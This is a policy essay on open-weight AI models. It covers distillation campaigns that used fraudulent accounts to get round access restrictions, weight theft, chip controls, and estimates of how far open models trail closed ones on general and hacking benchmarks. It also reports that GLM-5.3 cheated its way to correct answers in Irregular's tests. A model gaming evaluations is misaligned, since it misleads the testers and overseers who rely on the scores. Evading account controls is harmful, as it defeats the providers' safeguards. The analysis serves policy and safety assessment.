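In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect answers, and Google described similar attempts on Gemini, according to Just Security. On 23 April the US government accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, Axios (2026) reported.

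In June Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Lawfare reports 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might have, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to detect by looking at individual accounts.

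Anthropic's September report raised the number again. It named Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi among seven Chinese laboratories, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba in a period that began in May, according to WDEZ. This period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice. Anthropic also alleged that some Chinese laboratories had misused their own customers' data. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) describes this as leaking the data to Claude during distillation. On 8 September the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

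Moonshot has denied the Trump administration's claim that it built Kimi K3 through distillation, and credited the model to its own innovations. Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times by the day after the June accusation became public. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". China's commerce ministry said the American government's accusations had no basis in fact or law. Chinese officials have also argued that American companies do much the same.

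Tian is right that distillation is common, but this does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI can see the traffic on their own services, so they are well placed to know that someone was collecting answers on a large scale. But they also compete with the accused, and outsiders have to trust their judgement about who was behind the accounts. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models.

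The effect on Chinese models is much less certain. Exchange counts don't measure how much a student model learned, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and warns against assuming that their progress comes only from theft.

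In joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2 percent for the leading American models, even though it was much closer to them on general benchmarks. GLM-5.2 was similarly weak at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on Claude's answers. Those answers would include little about hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. A simpler explanation also fits the results: Moonshot may not have put much work into hacking.

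If The Decoder is right, filters that exist to prevent misuse also keep the most dangerous skills out of distilled models. Developers can also defend against distillation by checking customers' identities, looking for groups of accounts with similar requests, and hiding the model's full reasoning. Researchers at China's Army Engineering University have also worked on defences, and in January 2026 they proposed ways to mask what a model's answers reveal about its inner workings. All these defences have drawbacks, and Toner warns that many of them would also flag legitimate customers. She recommends sharing intelligence about attackers and helping companies monitor for every kind of misuse, since the same work protects against hackers and fraudsters.

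### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets nearly everything a download would have provided. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes stealing it difficult but possible. Size alone is weak protection, because a file as large as K3's would take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. Copying it would take more than four months if the developer limited all traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights to one megabit per second.

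The publicly known thefts from AI companies involved secrets other than model weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage over confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. A theft of weights might well stay secret, so the lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring.

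A state that stole a model's weights would probably not share them. Published weights are available to every state at once, and come with instructions and free software for running them. A developer that keeps its weights closed but guards them badly may therefore give the most capable rival state almost as much as publishing them would, while still keeping them from everyone else.

### Chips and openness

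Amodei considers openness "irrelevant" to the balance between China and the United States because he thinks China's supply of chips limits how powerful its models can be. His July statement for Anthropic relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so Amodei concludes that without American chips it cannot build more powerful models than the United States can. Distillation partly gets around the chip controls because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei thinks it can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

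The procurement records give this argument some support. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and other military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, compared with 15 that mentioned Huawei's alternative. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at that university, admitted in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". McFaul and Bresnick add that commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, build China's best models, many of them on American-designed chips. Slowing those companies should therefore slow the PLA too.

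Some restricted chips still reach China despite the export controls. In April 2026, a House panel described sophisticated smuggling networks (Pearson, 2026, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. Chinese developers are also learning to do without American hardware. Zhipu's GLM-5, for example, is compatible with Huawei's chips, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

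Free weights near the frontier weaken the controls in another way, because training a model takes vastly more computing than running it. A common rule of thumb puts the training cost at six operations for each weight and each token of training text. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. One PLA laboratory sought sixteen of these chips. With them, it would need about 31 years to train a model that requires 6 × 10²⁴ operations, but it could run the finished model on two of them within hours of downloading the weights. Publishing the weights therefore gives a rival the result of computing that export controls were meant to deny it.

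Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand chips do not enable "anything new". That is a fair point about training a leading model, but it applies much less to running one that somebody else has trained. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

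Amodei's claim that openness is irrelevant holds best for models that Chinese companies train themselves, which the PLA could probably obtain anyway, but it does not hold for an American release at the frontier. In his own view, answers bought through fraudulent accounts can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If so, the complete weights of a leading American model would make up for more of it.

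Even then, chips would matter. China would match the published model but would need its own training runs to get ahead of it. It would also need a great many chips to use the model heavily. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers when K3 became popular because it didn't have enough. An army can translate documents with a few smuggled servers, but it needs data centres to run tens of thousands of agents that search foreign networks for flaws around the clock, and chip controls can still limit how many of those data centres it can equip.

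## How far open models trail closed ones

Published weights are more useful to a rival the closer the model is to the frontier. Analysts usually express the distance as a lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of capability and the first open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about two to ten months. Some of this spread reflects real differences between models and subjects, but much of it comes from how analysts measure the lag.

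### Turning scores into months

A single benchmark cannot track the lag for long, because its scores no longer separate the leading models once they all answer nearly every question correctly. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into one score. They take an open model's score, find when a closed model first reached it, and count the days between the two results.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to score that high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier, so K3.1 Pro trailed by about two months at release. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open model, on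 1 December. Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, a lag of nearly six months.

The lag grows even when nobody releases anything. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and its lag had risen to 93 days because another 29 had passed. If a better open model appears every *T* days, and each one is *L* days behind when it comes out, the average lag over time is

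*L* + *T*/2.

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 100 days after K3's. With a lag at release of *L* = 64 days and *T* = 100 days between releases, the average lag over time is 114 days, almost twice the lag at release. Two analysts can therefore report very different lags for the same models if one measures at release and the other averages over time.

Both measure how old the open models' current abilities are, not how long open models will take to match today's best closed one. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 on 3 December, and nobody can measure how long that catch-up takes until an open model reaches the same score. Past lags are only a rough guide because they have gone up and down. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days behind on its release in 2024, DeepSeek R1 at 130 and Kimi K3 at 95.

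### The main estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI used its own combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to measure how long open models had taken to match closed ones at each score since January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual lags varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B was roughly level with the best closed model of its day.

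In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the lag again with a different method and got an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The test was lenient toward open models, because one counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of many random resamples of Epoch's benchmark results. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, could therefore count as tied with Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, even though it scored 151.6 and Gemini scored 153.5. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

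The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because the method changed and four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval.

CAISI (2026) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five subjects. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months before. On CAISI's scale V4 Pro scored 800, while GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so a gap of 460 points multiplies them by

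3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5.

GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, so an eight-month lag can make a large difference in practice.

GLM-5.2 did better two months later. CAISI matched its general ability to that of closed models about six months older, and its hacking ability to that of closed models a little over four months older.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only hacking. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those requiring ten years' experience. It also tested them on cyber ranges, where an attack takes many steps. The open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's internal tests of models released from January to September 2025, the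 lag had been six to ten months.

Epoch's latest figure is also for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Estimate | Models and subject | Lag | How the months are counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open models since 2023, general ability | 3 months | Average over the scores that open models reached |
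| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule | Average over every day of the period |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months | Back to the closed model it resembled |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability and hacking | About 6 and 4 months | Between release dates of similar models |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months | Between release dates of similar models |
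| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Back from the date of the estimate |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December | From the release of the weights, then to the present |

CAISI's trend lines compare American models with Chinese ones, while the other estimates compare closed models with open ones. At the frontier, the two comparisons are nearly the same.

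### Kimi K3's hacking tests

An open model can trail the frontier by much more in hacking than in general capability. Kimi K3 was about three months behind by Raschka's measure when Moonshot published its weights, but it did much worse in the joint hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI.

Their main test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering the faulty code and crashing the program, through reading and writing its memory, to running any code the attacker likes. K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent but less than half the leading American models' score. It did not reach the final stage on any of the flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20. Most of the damage comes from that stage, so the gap that matters to an attacker is larger than the gap in scores.

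The testers also ran K3 on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. They estimate a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts for the two best |

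One success in ten is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can keep trying. If the true chance is 10 percent, then 22 attempts give

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90,

or a 90 percent chance of at least one complete break-in. Ten attempts are too few to establish the true chance, though, and on a real network the failures might alert someone. The range has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route that its designers put there on purpose. The attacker also starts with a foothold inside the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once somebody has given it that foothold.

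They called the assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they could run only a selection of tests, so K3's overall hacking score depends on ExploitBench alone. As in CAISI's GLM-5.2 tests, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Differences of a few points between open models probably mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent here and 21.4 percent when CAISI tested it on ExploitBench for its own report.

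### GLM-5.3's scores and outside checks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, a few weeks after K3. According to eWeek, the company reported 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks. It scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench against 78.0 for Mythos 5, and completed 130 tasks against 247 in ExploitGym, a six-hour test.

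Z.ai produced these results itself, and Axios reported that the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by practising on such tasks. The ExploitBench comparison still looks credible, because Z.ai does not seem to have understated its competitor's performance. It reported a score of 78.0 percent for a leading American model, close to the 76.2 percent that UK AISI and CAISI had measured for the leading American models in July.

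Independent testers have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is strong, though they haven't confirmed all its scores. In September CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues. On FrontierSWE, an outside test of difficult programming projects, it ranked second to Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 ranked fifth, KrASIA reports. Irregular's test results were more mixed, and Pogorelec (2026) says in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model cheated in those tests. Cheating can raise a model's score above its actual skill, so testers need to check how it reached its answers as well as how many were correct.

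### Five months or seven

In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee described an open model as nearly equal to a closed one that was five months old. This is largely compatible with Epoch's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag, although Epoch's figure sounds less alarming.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind Epoch's estimate:

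| Model | Released | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 had overtaken GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, but not the two models from April, including GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. Epoch published its estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag on 16 October, which was 7.4 months after the release of GPT-5.4 and 5.8 months after that of GPT-5.5. But Z.ai had planned to publish the weights about two weeks after its announcement on 14 August. The same scores give a lag of roughly four to six months if it is measured to the end of August instead.

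Unlike Epoch's count, the phrase "near parity" also allows a small shortfall. GLM-5.3 was two points short of GPT-5.5 and five short of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4 percent, close to the 57.2 that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview in July. It is therefore fair to say that an open model came close to Anthropic's April model after five months, and that open models were six to seven months behind in mid-October. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests, so a one-month difference between estimates is not worth arguing about.

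### Public and private tests

Benchmark questions that anyone can read tend to make open models look better. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI, which had chosen its tests before seeing any results, arrived at eight months for the same model. Most of the difference came from a few tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
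|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| High-school competition mathematics (public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

The same pattern appears across a wider set of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The lag on each benchmark is the time between the first closed model crossing a score threshold and the first open model crossing it, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. This produced about 110 usable measurements. In spring 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The lag had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both public and private tests.

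The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train on the public questions, perhaps by accident, or adjust their models until the public scores go up. Epoch AI suspects this too, and thinks its four-month estimate may be too low as a result. But some of the lag measured on private tests may not be real. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. Some private tests have also not been fully private. OpenAI had access to material from one mathematics benchmark, which could have helped closed models and inflated the lag.

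A rival would be asking a model new questions, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how well it would work for them. The gap may be even wider on ordinary work. When Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

### Long tasks and limited effort

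Open models also seem to fall further behind as tasks get longer. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long attack in "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 but then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. The institute treats this as weaker evidence because it had far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. Better software around the model could fix the second problem without a new model.

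UK AISI thinks its results slightly understate what open models can do, because it did not look for the prompts, tools and settings that work best for each one. A determined attacker or a foreign army could spend months on such improvements. CAISI did at least check its installation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by reproducing a score the developer had reported, as it later did for GLM-5.2. That rules out a broken setup as the main explanation for its eight-month figure.

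Testers usually give each model the same number of tokens, but token prices vary widely. At the developers' list prices, one full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. The extra runs would help if V4 Pro fails through bad luck, but not if it lacks a skill the attack needs. The measured lag would probably be shorter if testers gave each model the same budget instead.

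### Models that nobody outside can test

Every estimate depends on which closed models it counts. Raschka includes only publicly available ones, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI says its own index has a similar limitation, because leading closed developers do not always release their best models. If a laboratory finishes a model three months before releasing it, its lead over open models is three months longer than the published estimate.

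The lag that matters depends on who is comparing the models. A company choosing a product cares about models it can buy. For the balance of power between states, the best unreleased model may matter more, because a government could use it in secret. China's laboratories may also have unreleased models, so comparing a secret American model with a published Chinese one could exaggerate America's lead.

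### The lag as preparation time

UK AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before someone releases an equally capable open model.

The institute warned in July that its estimate did not show how soon open models would repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By the end of the year it had an answer from tests on three new ranges with stronger defences, described in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi, which had open weights from November, matched the closed Mythos 5 from June, putting it about five months behind. Neither model completed the hardest range. The institute concluded that the gap had broadly held while the skill available to everyone had risen. On Raschka's general index Kimi was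 only two months behind, so a defender who relied on that figure would have expected this level of hacking skill much sooner than it arrived.

A defender can use the five-month lag only once it has access to the closed model, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to a small group. Repairs also take time. Only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had a known fix by 2 November, about seven months after it announced the model. Most of those projects evidently needed longer than five months, though a comparable open model would not necessarily find the same flaws.

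Developers of open models can add a little time by delaying the release of the weights, as Z.ai planned to do with GLM-5.3. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November. In both cases the developer could still close accounts during the delay, but many repairs take much longer than a few weeks.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to set up basic protections and use AI in their own defence. This advice suits a short, uncertain lead time better than a plan to fix every flaw before an open model arrives, because measures such as separating networks and limiting what each password can access also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. UK AISI's estimate covers only hacking, and the institute says not to apply it to other skills. Health authorities would need a separate estimate for misuse in biology, and probably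 far more than five months to prepare.

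## How the balance changes as the lag shrinks

A rival gains from an open release only to the extent that the new model is better than the best one it could otherwise use, whether its own or another country's. As Chinese open models approach the frontier, China has less to gain from an American release. The same trend gives everyone else, including criminals, better models to download.

The lag offers a rough way to do the subtraction. If the best model a rival can already use is *b* months behind the frontier and a new release is *r* months behind, the rival gains

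max(0, *b* − *r*) months.

If the rival's own developers keep pace with the frontier, this gain shrinks to zero over *b* − *r* months, because by then they will have reached the released model's level anyway. The total gain over that time is (*b* − *r*)²/2, so a release six months better than the rival's best gives the rival four times the total gain of one that is three months better. The gain can last longer if the rival also uses the weights to train its next model.

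The same lag in months can cover different amounts of progress. Three months that include April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped in hacking ability, matter more to an attacker than three ordinary ones. The lag also differs by subject. An American model could trail the Chinese ones overall and still give the People's Liberation Army (PLA) something new in biology, so analysts have to compare the models one skill at a time.

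### Three illustrative releases

Suppose China's best model has open weights and is three months behind the frontier, roughly where Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. All figures in this table are illustrative.

| Release | Months behind the frontier | Best model the rival already had | Rival's gain | Testers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American model that trails Chinese open models | 6 | China: 3 months behind | None | Another developer's model to take apart, but no new level of ability |
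| American model level with the frontier | 0 | China: 3 months behind | 3 months | Full access to abilities they could previously reach only through an API |
| Chinese model that is the best open one | 3 | China: the same model. A state with no AI laboratory: 6 months behind | None for China, 3 months for the other state | Full access to China's best model |

Testers get some value from an American model even if it trails the Chinese ones. It was trained differently and probably has different faults, and researchers can check whether an attack that works on Kimi also works on it. An American agency that refuses to run Chinese weights can test this model and use it. The PLA could study it to prepare attacks on its users, but would gain no new ability from running it.

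Releasing the weights of a frontier American model would help testers most. They could remove refusals like those that stopped SaferAI from measuring how well Claude Opus 4.7 hacks, and they could examine activations that only the developer had seen. China would gain three months in general ability and about five in hacking, where its open models are further behind. It would gain less if it has a better unreleased model. If its best model were a year behind, the same release would give it twelve months, and the total benefit over time would be sixteen times that of a three-month gain.

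The subtraction leaves out one large harm of releasing a frontier model with open weights. Defenders now have about five months to prepare before an open model matches a closed one at hacking, and they would lose that time.

When a Chinese company publishes the best open model, the PLA gains little, because it could probably have obtained the model anyway. The United States government gains no new capability, since American companies have better closed models. Testers, weaker states and businesses that want a cheap model gain the most. China may also benefit if foreign companies come to rely on its developers, a benefit that measures of capability don't capture.

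### Small steps that add up

Suppose American and Chinese developers take turns publishing, and each new model is one month more advanced than the best open model before it. A regulator could reasonably dismiss a single month. After twelve releases, however, anyone can download a model a full year more advanced than at the start. If *C*₀ is the level of the best open model at the beginning and *C*₁ to *C*₁₂ are the levels of the releases, then

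(*C*₁ − *C*₀) + (*C*₂ − *C*₁) + … + (*C*₁₂ − *C*₁₁) = *C*₁₂ − *C*₀.

A rule that allowed any release adding less than two months would therefore not limit what eventually became public. A developer could even evade it by making smaller, more frequent releases.

Bengio and colleagues raise this difficulty about marginal risk. They add that even the risk from one release is hard to estimate, because it depends on what people later do with the model. A regulator could instead compare each release with what was public on a fixed date, say a year earlier. The twelfth model would then count as a twelve-month increase. But its developer would be held responsible for eleven releases by other companies, and blocking it would keep only the last month of progress from the public.

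The reaction of OpenAI's Dean Ball to Kimi K3 in July shows how the two views can coexist. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Ball warned that the open approach makes AI "ungovernable". He also said he might accept open weights for a model with K3's level of marginal risk, and was surprised that the Chinese state had accepted them. A person can consistently tolerate one such release while objecting to a long series of them.

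### Capabilities that are dangerous at a fixed level

Subtracting one side's capabilities from the other's makes sense for two competing armies, because each cares about being ahead. It is much less useful for assessing the danger of a pandemic virus, which starts once a model can guide a small group through making one and grows with the number of groups that have such a model.

Suppose each holder of a model that could help build a biological weapon has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in any year. With 500 holders, the chance that at least one tries is about 0.5 percent a year. If publishing the weights raises the number of holders to 50,000, the chance rises to about 39 percent. A rival state that was already among the 500 gains nothing from the release, but an attempt by someone becomes nearly eighty times as likely.

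The first release to cross such a threshold adds most of the risk, because once people can download that model, blocking another of equal ability achieves little. The White House reportedly planned in August to extend its AI framework to open-weight models once they reached Mythos-level hacking ability, according to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*. GLM-5.3 came within a few points of Mythos Preview that same month. If the framework restrains only American developers, it may hold back models no more dangerous than one already public.

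The release of GLM-5.3 is also a rough test of how dangerous that level is. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, though with more cyberattacks.

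A wave of critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, which some people called "Black October". By the end of the month, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He expected companies to be forced into an expensive change in how they maintain software, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for that. He noted that the disruption had so far mostly affected people who run large digital products.

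October's events do not settle the question. The Next Web reported that researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits using OpenAI's and Google's models, so those flaws would have been found without GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 also played only a secondary part in the South Korean bank breaches. But two months is a short time for attackers to learn to use a new tool. So far the evidence fits Lambert's prediction of faster, more frequent attacks better than the prediction of a disaster. It does not cover biology, where one successful attack could be enough to cause a disaster.

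It can also be hard to say which model first crosses a threshold. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results from older open models on the same programs, according to R Street's *Model Panic*. Aisle compared its method to using "a thousand adequate detectives" instead of one brilliant one. The firms' task was easier because Anthropic had already announced that those programs contained flaws. Even so, a tester who runs only one copy of a model may underestimate what people can do with many copies working together.

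### The leader's margin

A release can also change how developers behave. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the race to build AI more capable than people would be closer if developers promptly published their code, algorithms and ideas. Competitors with the same methods would differ only in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the lead.

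Bostrom thought a close race would make it harder for a developer to pause, or to accept a slower or weaker system, for the sake of safety. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs six more months to make it controllable. With an eight-month lead it can do the work and still be first, but with a two-month lead it would fall four months behind. Similarly, a developer far ahead could run a safe system at a hundredth of the speed for a while and keep its lead, whereas one with close competitors might lose it. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

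Publishing weights has a weaker effect than the openness Bostrom described, because weights do not reveal the training methods and a follower still needs chips to train the next model. An American release would hardly change the leader's margin if it trailed Chinese open models, but a release at the frontier would reduce it sharply, since every well-equipped competitor could start from the leader's model.

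The margin between the leading American companies is already small, however, and open weights are not the reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking within the same month. A lead also improves safety only if the developer uses it for that purpose. Anthropic used its lead to give defenders a head start, but neither company stopped developing more capable models. Bostrom's argument is strongest if you expect the leader to slow down when it matters.

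Openness could also reduce the chance that one company or small group captures most of the benefits and power of advanced AI. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk's argument that the best defence against misuse is to give AI to as many people as possible. But Bostrom doubts that many AI systems would reliably keep one another in check. If they came from the same published design, they might share the same flaw. And if a technology such as an engineered microbe makes attack much easier than defence, more independent holders raise the chance that one of them will use it.

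Bostrom argued that computing power matters more when methods are public, which favours whoever has the most chips. That would give the United States an advantage over China as long as export controls work. The advantage would matter less if the next important advance were an idea that a small team could add to what everyone already knew. Bostrom considered openness mostly beneficial in the short term and reached no single verdict on the long term.

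### Developers change course

Meta once released its strongest models openly, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". In July 2025, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of more powerful AI (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot and reported that Meta's shares rose 6 percent.

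Meta partly reversed course on 10 August. It published Muse Glimmer, a group of models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. It also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In an essay, Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models and said the goal should be to make American ones the best in the world. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) suggests that Meta may have wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg also promised to give Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

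The larger model followed on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model can run on Apple desktop computers.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called them "complementary" to its other products, and the company kept its strongest models closed. OpenAI judged the danger against a fixed threshold and reported that even the versions it had fine-tuned for harmful purposes did not reach the capability levels it classes as high-risk.

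By August 2026 Brockman was more worried about other companies' open models. In *The Defender's Window*, an essay written after the intrusion at Hugging Face, he wrote that OpenAI had begun that year to release its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, but that open models had since come within a few months of the frontier. He expected an open model due at the end of August to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* identifies that model as GLM-5.3, based on a link in the essay.

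The essay urges companies to find and fix their own weaknesses quickly, and suggests OpenAI's products among other tools. Brockman did not ask the government to block the model. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that when journalists asked in July about a possible ban on Chinese models, Brockman had told them that "having more models is a good thing". These positions are compatible if Brockman thinks a ban would not keep the models from attackers.

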